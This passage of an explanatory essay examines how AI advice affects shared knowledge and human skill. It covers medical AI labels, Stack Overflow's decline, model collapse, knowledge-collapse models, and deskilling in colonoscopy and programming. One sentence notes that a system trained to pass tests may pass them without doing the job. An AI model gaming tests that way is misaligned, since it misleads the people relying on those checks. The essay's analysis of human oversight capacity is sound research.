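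The managers looked for an explanation and began to doubt the labels, the answers developers use to train and test a system. Developers call these answers the *ground truth*, which basically means information they assume to be true, according to a definition cited in *Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction*. For the bone-age tool, the ground truth was the average of three radiologists' estimates. Radiologists estimate bone age by comparing an X-ray with a reference atlas, but there are several atlases, and one radiologist may give different answers on different days. Further tests can do little to resolve these differences. The hospital compared the tool with the average of two of its own radiologists' estimates, so a discrepancy could have come from the tool, the developers' experts or the hospital's.

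A hospital that compares systems by testing them against experts' answers can end up buying the worse one. Suppose, for illustration, that experts answer a yes-or-no question correctly 90 per cent of the time. A system that copies all their answers scores 100 per cent on the test, although it is right only 90 per cent of the time. A system that is right 95 per cent of the time, with errors unrelated to the experts', agrees with them in only 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 86 per cent of cases. Training also favours copying the experts' mistakes, because it rewards matching their labels. Averaging many labels cancels out some random slips, so a system can become more accurate than the individual experts who labelled its training data, but averaging cannot remove a mistake that most of them share.

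The two breast-cancer tools had better training labels, which came largely from biopsies or a year's follow-up. For these tools, the problem was the hospital's own test, which for most patients treated one radiologist's opinion as the right answer. One manager said that the mammogram tool and the radiologist had both often been wrong. The test therefore can't establish that the breast-cancer tools were bad. Even a biopsy depends on human judgement, because doctors perform one only if somebody has seen or felt something suspicious.

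Lebovitz and colleagues argue that experts cope with uncertainty through habits that labels do not record. Radiologists normally compare a mammogram with the patient's earlier ones, and the profession considers it malpractice not to. But the experts who read mammograms for an AI tool's developers saw only the current image, because the developers wanted a fair comparison with the tool, which used only that image.

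The hospital still went ahead with three of the tools. The chest tool only changed the order in which radiologists read the X-rays, so some false alarms were acceptable. The existing way of measuring brain tumours was so poor that one manager thought almost anything would be an improvement. For the two breast-cancer tools, the managers could see the risks but could not tell whether there were any benefits.

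### Feedback and news

People who score a chatbot's answers can reward only the qualities they notice. If citations sway them as easily as they swayed the physicians in the earlier experiment, training on their scores will make a chatbot better at supporting its mistakes with citations. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins complains that this work falls to young gig workers who follow a scoring guide. She proposes that senior practitioners audit a system's outputs over long periods, with the authority to turn the failures they find into new standards and training material.

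A system also needs to learn about changes in the world. At the time of the hospital study, American rules required developers to freeze a diagnostic tool before seeking approval, and to seek approval again for any improvement. A chatbot can find recent information on the web only if somebody has published it. Programmers used to publish such information routinely when they came across a new tool. Among Stack Overflow questions about the programming language Python, the share concerning OpenAI's programming interface rose from 0.008 to 0.150 per cent after the release of ChatGPT. An older archive could not have answered most of those questions, because the tools were new.

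### Are the shared sources drying up?

People have nearly stopped asking questions on Stack Overflow. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) reports counts from the site's own database.

| Period | New questions |
|---|---|
| 2016, the busiest year | 2,183,926 |
| 2020 | 1,855,259 |
| 2022 (ChatGPT appeared on 30 November) | 1,336,266 |
| 2023 | 788,512 |
| 2024 | 398,648 |
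| 2025 | 108,981 |
| January to July 2026 | 12,322 |

The decline may also have causes other than AI, since the numbers were already falling before ChatGPT. The site had a reputation for hostile moderation. In one sample of 968 posts by new users, 49 per cent were closed, got no response or were voted down without explanation. But users had complained about hostile moderation for years while still asking more than a million questions a year. Han and colleagues estimate that by November 2025, questions about 30 programming languages had fallen about 80 per cent below the level predicted by the earlier trend. The languages with the most material on the site tended to lose the most questions, as one would expect if people were turning to models trained on that material. Hostile moderation doesn't obviously explain this pattern.

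Easy questions became rarer much faster than hard ones. Han and colleagues had a language model grade 54,600 Python questions, and found that the share of basic questions fell from 33 to 7 per cent while the share of advanced ones rose from 15 to 54 per cent. They conclude that easy knowledge erodes first while complex knowledge persists, but these are shares of a rapidly shrinking total. If the same shares held for the whole site, the number of advanced questions would have fallen by roughly 70 per cent, from about 200,000 in 2022 to about 59,000 in 2025.

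Early studies could miss this. Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?* describes a study by Sharma and Li of questions from 2018 to 2023. The number that combined topics in new ways rose by 3.9 per cent, or about 1,672 a month, around the release of ChatGPT. In July 2026, the entire site received only 1,442 questions of any kind.

Banning AI-written answers from a question-and-answer site doesn't seem to bring people back. *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities* (2026) cites earlier work by Wang and Zheng, who found that questions and answers both declined after a ban and attributed part of the fall in questions to the fall in answers.

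Programmers presumably have as many problems as ever, but they now take many of them to a chatbot, which may help them faster and more politely than the volunteers did. The chatbot's developer may be able to learn from these conversations, but other AI developers and programmers cannot read them.

The evidence about Wikipedia is much weaker and mostly concerns readers. Computing's *Wikipedia reports traffic drop, blames AI search and social media* (2025) reports that the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts the encyclopedia, counted 8 per cent fewer human page views between March and August 2025 than in the same months of 2024. *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) describes a University of Washington estimate that Google's AI summaries cut Wikipedia's visits from searches by about 5 per cent, though Google disputes the measure. The foundation fears that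 fewer visitors will mean fewer volunteers, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors*.

Chatbots may reduce contributions to Wikipedia, but researchers have not yet clearly detected this effect. *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (Lyu, Siderius and colleagues, 2025) found that articles similar to what ChatGPT would write lost views compared with other articles, but the evidence of a similar fall in edits was inconclusive. *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (Reeves, Świeczkowska and colleagues, 2026) examined almost 25 years of edits to the English Wikipedia. Editing peaked around 2007, and edits to articles have since fallen by about 55 per cent, so most of the decline cannot be due to chatbots. Edits to policy pages dropped by 22 per cent relative to article edits when ChatGPT appeared, but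 the trend did not change lastingly. Because the study used article edits as its baseline, it cannot show whether AI reduced article edits themselves.

### Learning from a model's own output

As people write less in public and models write more, the text developers collect from the web will increasingly come from earlier models. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in 2024 that models trained repeatedly on such output deteriorate, a process they called model collapse.

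Chance alone can make a rare topic disappear when models are trained on the output of earlier models. Suppose 100 human texts include one about a rare disease. A model learns exactly how common each topic is and writes 100 new texts, which become the only training material for the next model. The probability that none of them mentions the disease is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 per cent, and if none does, no later model can recover it. If the process continues for long enough, the disease has a 99 per cent chance of disappearing and a 1 per cent chance of becoming the only topic left.

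Keeping the human texts prevents this. If developers train each new model on the original 100 texts as well as the latest 100 artificial ones, at least one of the 200 texts is always about the disease. In 2024 Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found a similar result in experiments with real models. Performance got worse when each generation's output replaced the earlier data, but not when the output was added to the original human data. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) cites later work finding that artificial text can make training more efficient when it supplements human text, often by rephrasing it, but that training only on artificial text can make a model worse.

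Developers can probably avoid model collapse as long as they keep their archives and can tell which texts people wrote. But an archive from 2022 contains no information about a disease that appeared in 2026, and developers can't make up for unrecorded observations by mixing old texts.

### How good advice could destroy shared knowledge

Acemoglu and colleagues mainly study why people might stop making such observations. In their model, everyone faces a task with a general part and a personal part. An investor, for instance, has to understand both how markets work and her own circumstances. She estimates each, and in the simplest version of the model she succeeds only if both estimates are close enough to the truth.

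The model describes knowledge by its precision, which as before is one divided by the variance of the errors. Let X be the precision of the general knowledge that a community shares, and Y the precision of what one person knows about her own case. An estimate with precision p is close enough with probability

G(p) = 2Φ(√p) − 1

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. A precision of 1 gives a 68 per cent chance of being close enough, and a precision of 4 gives 95 per cent.

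The investor can improve her chances by making an effort to learn, e. This costs her eᵅ/α, where α is greater than 1 and sets how quickly further effort becomes more costly. Her knowledge of her own case is then

Y = Y₀ + λe + τ

where Y₀ is what she knew already, λ is how much she learns per unit of effort, and τ is the precision of the advice she gets from an AI system. Her effort also adds a little to general knowledge, perhaps because she explains to others what she found out. But her own contribution is too small to make any difference to her, so she ignores it when deciding how much effort to make.

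Better advice reduces her effort because extra precision is worth less to someone who already has plenty. If she starts with a precision of 1, one more unit raises her chance of getting the personal part right from 68 to 84 per cent. If the advice has already brought her to 5, one more unit raises that chance only from 97 to 99 per cent. Greater general knowledge increases her effort, because knowing her own circumstances is of little use if she is wrong about how markets work.

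General knowledge also goes out of date. From one period to the next, it changes according to

1/X_next = 1/(X + ce) + Σ²

where Σ² measures how much the world has changed, and c combines the number of people who pool their knowledge with how informative their contributions are. If people make too little effort to keep up with the changes, X falls. Learning about their own cases then becomes less worthwhile, so they make even less effort.

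This spiral can reach zero only if people respond strongly enough to incentives. If the reward for effort falls by 1 per cent, effort falls by 1/(α − 1) per cent. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that zero knowledge is a trap when 1/(α − 1) is greater than 4. When X is small, halving it cuts the effort needed to maintain it to about a quarter. But if 1/(α − 1) is 6, the same halving leads people to cut their effort to about an eighth, so the shortfall gets worse. If 1/(α − 1) is less than 4, better advice still reduces general knowledge but cannot reduce it to zero. Compulsory training can keep this number low, because a medical student has to learn anatomy however good the software is.

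The table shows the long-run results of these equations for an invented community that starts with plenty of general knowledge, where α = 1.2, Y₀ = λ = 1, c = 10,000 and Σ² = 0.1.

| Precision of the advice (τ) | Personal part right | General part right | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no AI) | 68% | 98% | 67% |
| 0.2 | 73% | 95% | 69% |
| 0.5 | 78% | 76% | 59% |
| 0.6 | 79% | 0% | 0% |

Moderately precise AI advice helps, but more precise advice does harm, and above a precision of about 0.56 all general knowledge eventually disappears, even though everyone who follows the advice is making the best choice available to them. Below that threshold, the outcome also depends on how much general knowledge the community has at the start. At a precision of 0.5, knowledge collapses if people initially get the general part right less than about a third of the time. Without AI, they can recover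 even if they initially get it right only 3 per cent of the time.

### Should anyone make the advice worse?

Acemoglu and colleagues show that a government could prevent the collapse of general knowledge by adding noise to the advice. If general knowledge has already fallen too far, the government would withhold the advice completely until people had rebuilt that knowledge, and then permanently cap the advice's precision at the best level, which is near 0.2 in the invented community.

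This would be hard to defend to a patient who needs the advice now. In the model, a policy's value is its average result over an endless future, so a finite period of worse decisions does not affect that value, however many people it harms. A regulator would also need to know where the threshold is, and nobody has measured it for any real profession.

Pooling knowledge better is a less painful remedy. MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary of the model, mentions public forums, professional networks, open repositories and internet search as ways to do this. In the model, pooling always makes people better off and collapse less likely. However, the precision of advice at which knowledge collapses grows only with the logarithm of the number of people who share what they learn. A large community would have to grow to roughly the square of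 its size to tolerate advice twice as precise.

How AI systems pool people's beliefs may also matter. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues examine systems that learn from people's beliefs and feed the results back to them. They find that systems trained on local or topic-specific data reliably improve learning, and that replacing these with a single global system makes people's beliefs less accurate on at least one subject.

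In *Discussion of “AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse” and the geopolitical backdrop*, Fetzer thinks the model understates the danger, because financial markets reward private predictions about people far more than checking and sharing knowledge. He proposes public institutions that would pay for verification as well as novelty. In the model's terms, these payments would privately reward people for the contribution they now ignore.

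### Who is missing from the model?

Everyone in the model is alike, lives for one period and learns only for personal benefit. Robbins objects that this leaves out older specialists, whom she compares to grandmothers. Anthropologists have argued that women who lived past childbearing age helped human societies survive by providing for the young and passing on what they knew. Likewise, a retired surgeon who teaches does so for her students and her reputation. AI advice gives her no reason to stop, because it replaces a private benefit she was never working for. People also differ in how much they enjoy learning, and some would go on studying markets even if an AI system managed all their money.

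If even a few such people keep adding to general knowledge, it no longer falls to zero. Acemoglu and colleagues reach the same result when they allow for synthetic data, meaning knowledge that AI systems produce without human effort. They add a constant s to the equation:

1/X_next = 1/(X + ce + s) + Σ²

They prove that some general knowledge then always survives, but that better personal advice still reduces it. They take this to mean their main results continue to hold. But less general knowledge doesn't necessarily leave people worse off. In the invented community, people contributed about 7.6 units of precision per period before AI. If machines or teachers contribute 1 unit regardless, advice with a precision of 0.6 no longer causes a collapse. People then get the general part right 92 per cent of the time and both parts right 73 per cent of the time, which is better than any row of the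 table. With perfect advice, they would get both right 90 per cent of the time. With these figures, an independent source about an eighth as productive as people were before AI is enough to remove the argument for making the advice worse.

It is less certain that older specialists could keep up such a contribution. A surgeon who retires today learned her trade without AI, and if young surgeons learn less because they rely on it, fewer people will have her skills in forty years. Specialists also need some way to contribute. Many experts answered strangers' questions on Stack Overflow for free, but they can't contribute this way when people don't post questions.

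### Where machines can check their own answers

Synthetic data is most promising where a computer can tell whether an answer is right. AlphaGo Zero, a program that Google DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without studying any human games. The rules determined who had won, so every game produced a reliable label with almost no extra work. Acemoglu and colleagues also cite programs that search for faster ways to multiply matrices, and systems that learn to prove theorems by submitting attempts to a proof checker. Such systems can discover things no person has written down, as AI-found proofs have since shown.

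Few tasks are as easy to check as Go.

| Task | What reveals a wrong answer | What people still provide |
|---|---|---|
| Winning at Go | The rules, at the end of the game | The rules |
| Proving a given theorem | A proof checker | The theorem, and a view on whether it is worth proving |
| Writing a program | Running it against tests | Tests that reflect what users want |
| Forecasting tomorrow's rain | Rain gauges, a day later | A network of gauges |
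| Finding breast cancer | A biopsy, or years of follow-up | Decisions about whom to examine, and records of what happened |
| Estimating bone age | Other experts' opinions | The labels themselves |
| Advising a frail patient about a risky drug | The outcome of the option he chose, but not of the others | His priorities |

A check covers only what somebody has specified, so a program may pass every test and still delete a customer's files in a situation that the tests left out. If developers train a system to pass tests, it may also learn to pass them without doing the job. Good tests therefore matter more, but writing them takes much less human work than writing millions of correct programs.

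Further down the table, the check depends on people or on events that a computer cannot speed up. More computing power lets a system play another million games of Go overnight, but it doesn't make a missed tumour visible any sooner. A system could generate a million artificial mammograms, but the labels would come from what it had already learned about how cancer looks, including its mistakes.

Software is therefore a special case. The best evidence that AI is shrinking a human source of knowledge comes from programming, one of the fields where AI can most easily manage without that source. A system that has no recent Stack Overflow answer about a new tool can often install the tool, try several commands and see which one works. The mammogram classifier cannot check in a similar way whether a patient it cleared had cancer. Somebody has to examine her again, record the result and send it to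 the developers.

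## Do people who rely on a machine lose the skill needed to check it?

Anyone who re-examines a patient to check a classifier's result has to be able to recognise a cancer without its help. Radiologists learn to do this by reading thousands of scans, and a hospital with a good classifier gives them fewer reasons to keep doing so. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) raised the same worry about lost skill in industrial processes, where automatic controllers had taken over work that operators used to do by hand.

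### Losing a skill, never learning it and not using it

Bainbridge observed that designers who try to get rid of operators because they consider them unreliable still leave them the tasks that nobody could work out how to automate. Operators also have to monitor the automatic system and take over, or call for help, when it goes wrong. Taking over requires manual skill, and finding the fault requires diagnostic skill. Experienced operators can move a process smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, whereas a beginner keeps overshooting. Manual skill fades without use, so an operator who has spent years watching a controller may be little better than a beginner. But operators have to take over when something unusual is happening, which makes the job harder than the routine work they gave up.

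An operator may miss a fault for reasons other than losing a skill. In *AI as Teammate*, Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026) distinguish deskilling, in which a skill declines through disuse, from never-skilling, in which people never acquire a skill they should have, and mis-skilling, in which they learn something flawed that passes for competence. A person may also have the skill and not use it, as in automation bias. These problems need different remedies. A radiologist whose skill has declined needs practice, while a trainee who never learned needs teaching. A competent radiologist who has stopped looking closely may only need to see the classifier's score at a different time.

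Researchers have to test the same people without the system, before and after a period of relying on it, to find out whether they have lost a skill. Finding out whether beginners fail to acquire one requires comparing those who trained with the system and those who trained without it. Tests with the system switched on can't settle either question, because people who miss its errors may not have been looking for them.

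### Colonoscopy in Poland and Norway

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced software for spotting growths in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients afterwards. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience does not explain the drop.

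Whether lost skill caused the decline is much less certain. The researchers did not randomly assign patients to the two periods. On 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 of these examinations in the second period, compared with 795 in the first. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have hurried. The researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent looking. However, the decline remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

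The study's results from days when the software was active add to the doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients on those days, down from 28.4 per cent before the software was introduced, although after adjustment this smaller drop could be due to chance. If the doctors had only become worse at searching without the software, using it should have made up for much of the loss, since in randomised trials it raises detection by about 8 percentage points. Detection would be expected to fall both with and without the software if the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that doctors in the comparison groups of those trials had become worse through exposure to AI, which would make the software look more useful than it is.

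Sánchez searched for studies of clinical deskilling and found direct evidence only in the one by Budzyń and colleagues, though changes over time, in the patients or in the season might explain its result. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. Budzyń and colleagues, answering their critics, described their study as a way to generate hypotheses.

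In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) tested the hypothesis with a stronger design. Thirteen Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without software, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

| Doctors | Before | With the software | After its removal |
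|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did detectably worse after the software was removed than before it was introduced. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were somewhere between 24 per cent lower and 12 per cent higher than at the start. The Polish study's best estimate was a 31 per cent fall in the odds of finding an adenoma, but its margin of error overlaps with the Norwegian study's.

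Both studies could be right. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so the effect may wear off once doctors stop using it. The last phase of the Norwegian study also lasted months, so doctors who began it out of practice could have recovered before it ended. The two studies also counted different things. A doctor who overlooks more tiny adenomas would do worse on the Polish measure but not on the Norwegian one. In Poland, doctors found about as many advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, after the software arrived as before.

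If the decline disappears soon after doctors stop using the software, they probably hadn't lost the skill that Bainbridge had in mind, but may have become less attentive. An experiment by Troya and colleagues, cited by Budzyń and colleagues, found that doctors moved their eyes less across the screen when using such software. A habit of waiting for the software to mark something could carry over to the days without it.

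For beginners, the limited evidence from colonoscopy is reassuring. In the Norwegian study, inexperienced doctors improved while they had the software and were no worse afterwards, though the months of experience they had gained may partly explain this. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*) compared six doctors' later independent work and found better results among those who had trained with AI. Six doctors are too few to settle the question, but software that marks polyps on the screen could plausibly also teach trainees what polyps look like.

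### Learning to program with an assistant

People may learn much less from an assistant that does the whole task. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a code library for running several operations at once. A randomly chosen half got an AI assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write complete solutions. Everybody had up to 35 minutes for two programming tasks and then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

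Programmers with the assistant scored about 4 points lower on the 27-point quiz. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), a summary by the company where Tamkin works, gives the averages as 50 per cent with the assistant and 67 per cent without it. Programmers with the assistant finished about two minutes sooner on average, which could be due to chance. The biggest difference in scores was on questions about finding errors in code, a skill needed to review AI-written programs. Programmers without the assistant ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, and Shen and Tamkin think this is how they learned.

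Some people learned a lot with the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of its users into six groups.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
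| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The twelve people in the bottom three rows averaged 69 per cent, about the same as those who worked without AI, while the twelve in the top three averaged 33 per cent. This doesn't prove that asking questions protects learning, because people chose how to use the assistant and the curious ones might have scored well anyway. Access to the assistant was assigned at random, though, so the results do show that having it lowered the average score. People took the quiz minutes after the tasks, so it can't show whether the lower scorers would have caught up after a few weeks of using Trio. Anthropic expects a larger effect from newer coding agents, which require less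 of the programmer's involvement than a chat window does.

Competitive programming provides evidence over a longer period. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users from 2018 to 2025 on Codeforces, a practice and contest site that does not enforce any limit on AI. Yao linked these users to the entrants of two international, in-person competitions that prohibit AI. AI-assisted submissions can be identical whether a programmer used AI to practise better or to avoid practising. The records suggest that the competitions' qualifying rounds admit people who practise with AI and exclude those who use it instead of practising.

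An employer who sees only finished work has no direct test of whether workers are learning the skills needed to check it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that current data on AI at work mostly measure how workers use skills they already have, and rarely how they form new ones. A company could therefore see its output rise for years while its junior staff learned little, and discover this only when it needed them to find an error. The paper does not claim that this is already happening on a large scale.

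### Skilled people who don't check

People who have the necessary skill may still not use it. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026), 20 professionals at a large technology company spent half an hour working with an AI agent to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. The data did not record who had left, as the instructions stated, so participants had to construct a substitute.

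The agent made a circular model when left to itself. For instance, it might define likely leavers as people who attend few meetings and send few messages, and then use their meetings and messages to "predict" who will leave. Such a model appears to be more than 90 per cent accurate but gives no information about who will actually leave. Eleven of the 15 participants who produced a trained model made this kind of error.

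Afterwards, the researchers asked participants how their models worked. The seven who understood their work best had completed an average of 30 per cent of the required output, compared with 76 per cent for the eleven who understood it less well. Two designers handed in complete reports but could not answer any of the questions. The better-understood work was also somewhat more valid, but that difference could be due to chance. Participants who had said beforehand that they trusted AI were more confident in their results, though their results were no better.

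The results from the experienced participants are the most informative about skill. On average, they understood more than twice as much of their own work as the others did, but three of the eight scored zero. One had passed the job to several agents without looking at their intermediate steps, and ran out of time before reviewing the result. Half an hour is too short to lose years of training in statistics, so these people presumably still had the skill but did not use it. The study is small, and Ma and colleagues treat their findings as hypotheses. The company normally gives job applicants several days for this task, so the trade-off between finishing and understanding may be much milder when people have more time.

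Advice can also keep people from using knowledge that the machine lacks. In experiments published in 2021, Andreas Fügener and colleagues had people classify images with advice from an AI system. The participants became more accurate individually, but their answers became more alike, and they contributed less of the knowledge that makes complementarity possible. However, the experiments measured what people answered when they had advice, and people who stop contributing knowledge may still have it.

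### Why a better checker can leave people less prepared

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models how much skill an organisation will choose to maintain, which none of the studies above measured. Verification capacity is people's ability to detect a given kind of error without the system's help. In the model, staff check work for errors, such as changes to a computer program, with the help of an automated checker that sometimes breaks down.

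Evidence of an error comes from what any untrained person would notice, from the staff's trained skill and from the checker. The model gives each source a precision and adds them up. If staff are allowed to raise a false alarm on 5 per cent of sound work, the share of errors they catch is

Φ(√(b + K + G) − 1.645)

where b is the precision of what anyone would notice, K that of trained skill and G that of the checker, which drops to zero when it fails. As before, Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

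Extra skill is worth less when the checker is strong. If staff have a skill of 2.46 and b is 0.25, they catch 72 per cent of errors with a weak checker (G = 2.25), and one more unit of skill raises this to 79 per cent. With a strong checker (G = 16), the same extra unit raises it only from 99.6 to 99.7 per cent. Skill costs money, because staff have to do some work by hand or attend training, and part of it fades every period. An organisation with a strong checker therefore maintains less of it.

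The table shows three organisations after a long time without a breakdown. They differ only in their checkers, and each minimises the total cost of errors, practice and training.

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Skill | Errors caught with the checker | Caught when it first fails | Caught five periods later | Caught ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 100% | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
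| Medium | 31% | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Strong | 0% | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

The organisation with the strong checker catches nearly all errors until the checker fails, and then catches about a fifth of them. In the model, its managers choose this arrangement even though they foresee the loss of skill and bear the full consequences of every error. The strong checker is still the better choice on average. Over a long period in which the checkers are out of action a fifth of the time, the organisation with the strong checker misses 8.8 per cent of errors, compared with 15.0 per cent for the one with the weak checker.

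The average is misleading if errors are more common during breakdowns. For example, a major software update could disable the checker and introduce new errors on the same day. Managers may also bear only part of the harm. If the organisation with the medium checker bore 30 per cent of the harm, it would keep so little skill that it would catch 23 per cent of errors when the checker first failed, instead of 50 per cent.

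A regulator could require every organisation to be able to catch at least half of the errors during any breakdown. This would add no cost with the weak or medium checker. With the strong checker, it would raise the organisation's costs by about 15 per cent, from 0.70 to 0.81 in the model's units. The medium checker costs 1.20, so in this example an organisation can buy the strong checker, pay for practice and still spend less.

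All of these figures come from an invented organisation, and the argument depends on the checker being a substitute for skill. Some tools complement skill instead. For example, a checker that found strange cases only an expert could resolve would make expertise more valuable as the checker improved. Gan and Gan also assume that the staff and the checker make independent errors. They acknowledge that existing evidence, including the Polish study, does not isolate the mechanism. To isolate it, they propose introducing a checker to teams in random order and regularly testing the teams without it.

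### Why retraining comes too late

An organisation might plan to retrain people when the checker fails. Suppose it needs a skill of 1 to catch enough errors without the checker, loses 10 per cent of its skill each period, and has to wait four periods before new training has any effect. If it has exactly 1 when the checker fails, it meets the requirement for the first set of decisions. Its skill then falls to 0.90, 0.81 and 0.729 for the next three, all below what it needs. To have 1 left for the fourth set, it must start with

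1 / 0.9³ = 1.372

In general, the starting skill must equal the required skill divided by q^(L − 1), where q is the share that survives each period and L is the number of periods before training takes effect. If training took eight periods, the organisation would need to start with 2.09. It would need less if some staff were already in training, qualified help could arrive sooner, or checking by hand during the breakdown kept people in practice.

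During a breakdown, staff can also flag more work as suspicious. If the organisation with the strong checker accepts false alarms on 20 per cent of sound work instead of 5, it immediately catches 50.6 per cent of errors instead of 21.5. Somebody has to deal with the false alarms, which in a hospital would include needless recalls.

Everything so far assumes that people know the checker has failed. If it keeps running but misses a new kind of error, nobody starts retraining. Gan and Gan suggest testing staff and checker separately on new cases with known answers, if necessary by planting errors in work that people have already verified. These tests have to be large. A test with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases can distinguish a team that would catch half of the errors from one that would catch 90 per cent, but it can't detect the skill lost in a single period.

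### Practice rules for pilots and reactor operators

Aviation authorities have dealt with fading skills for longer than hospitals have. Gan and Gan describe how, after errors in manual flying increased, the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines in 2013 to have pilots fly by hand more often, both in training and on ordinary flights. Three years later, the Department of Transportation's Inspector General found that the agency was not well placed to determine how often pilots did so.

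Practice does seem to help people keep their skills. Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann tested 126 airline pilots and found that recent flying was a better predictor than total experience of how well they flew a precise approach by hand. Stephen Casner and colleagues found that pilots who relied on automation kept their manual control skills better than the cognitive skills needed to fly by hand.

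Some American rules set a minimum amount of practice.

| | Airline pilots | Nuclear reactor operators |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum practice | Three takeoffs and landings in that type of aircraft in the past 90 days | Seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter |
| Further requirements | | A yearly operating test, and yearly practice of specified emergencies, on a simulator if necessary |
| If operators fall short | | 40 hours of shift work under supervision before they return |

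The pilots' minimum counts takeoffs and landings, so a pilot could meet it while losing the cognitive skills that Casner and colleagues found more fragile. The reactor rules are better suited to Bainbridge's problem because they include practice for emergencies that seldom arise on ordinary shifts and a test of whether that practice has worked. The EU's AI Act requires competent overseers, but Gan and Gan note that it does not specify how they should stay competent when AI does the routine work.

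A hospital could adopt similar rules. In a letter responding to the Polish study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend regular periods of work or simulation with AI switched off, and separate records of how well doctors perform with and without it. Switching AI off for real patients could mean missing some of their tumours to keep doctors skilled for future patients. Radiologists can avoid this by practising on old mammograms of women whose outcomes the hospital already knows. This also tests how many cancers they find, though radiologists who know they are being tested may look harder than usual.

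### When losing a skill does no harm

People have given up many skills without regret, and few accountants today could add long columns of figures as fast as their predecessors. Van de Sande and colleagues make this argument about colonoscopy. When software reliably takes over part of a task, doctors practise that part less and can turn to others, such as checking that they have seen the whole surface of the bowel. In their view, this shift is unsafe only if institutions fail to preserve the abilities people need when the software is absent, degraded or misleading. They compare the shift to those brought by calculators and autopilots. With autopilots, the authorities did try to preserve the skill, by encouraging pilots to fly by hand.

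Programmers also report gaining abilities. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) reports a survey that asked 331 Microsoft developers what AI let them do that they couldn't do before. About 37 per cent described work that had previously been beyond them, and 12 per cent described new kinds of work, such as building for AI agents and directing them. Because the survey asked about gains and relied on self-assessment, it can't show whether the developers also lost abilities. Choudhuri adds that AI can supply skill faster than it can reliably judge its own work, which leaves developers to judge it.

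Losing a skill is harmless if nobody needs it to catch the system's errors or to do without the system. Gan and Gan argue that an organisation needs to keep little or no human skill in reserve if it has another good check, can safely postpone the decision or suspend the service, or can get independent experts in time. Someone whose calculator breaks can easily borrow another, whereas a pilot whose automation fails in flight cannot postpone taking over. A second AI system can count as another check, but only for errors it doesn't share with the first. Keeping the skill also doesn't help with errors that even a well-practised person would miss.

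People may still learn a skill they need by practising an obsolete one. Shen and Tamkin expect remembering the exact form of commands to matter less as AI writes more code, and they left it out of their quiz for a related reason. But the people who had the assistant write everything did poorly on the quiz, which covered skills that code reviewers still use. A school or company that drops an obsolete task has to find out what else people were learning from it and teach that another way. People's unaided work may also supply knowledge that others and future systems depend on, as in the model of collapsing shared knowledge described earlier.

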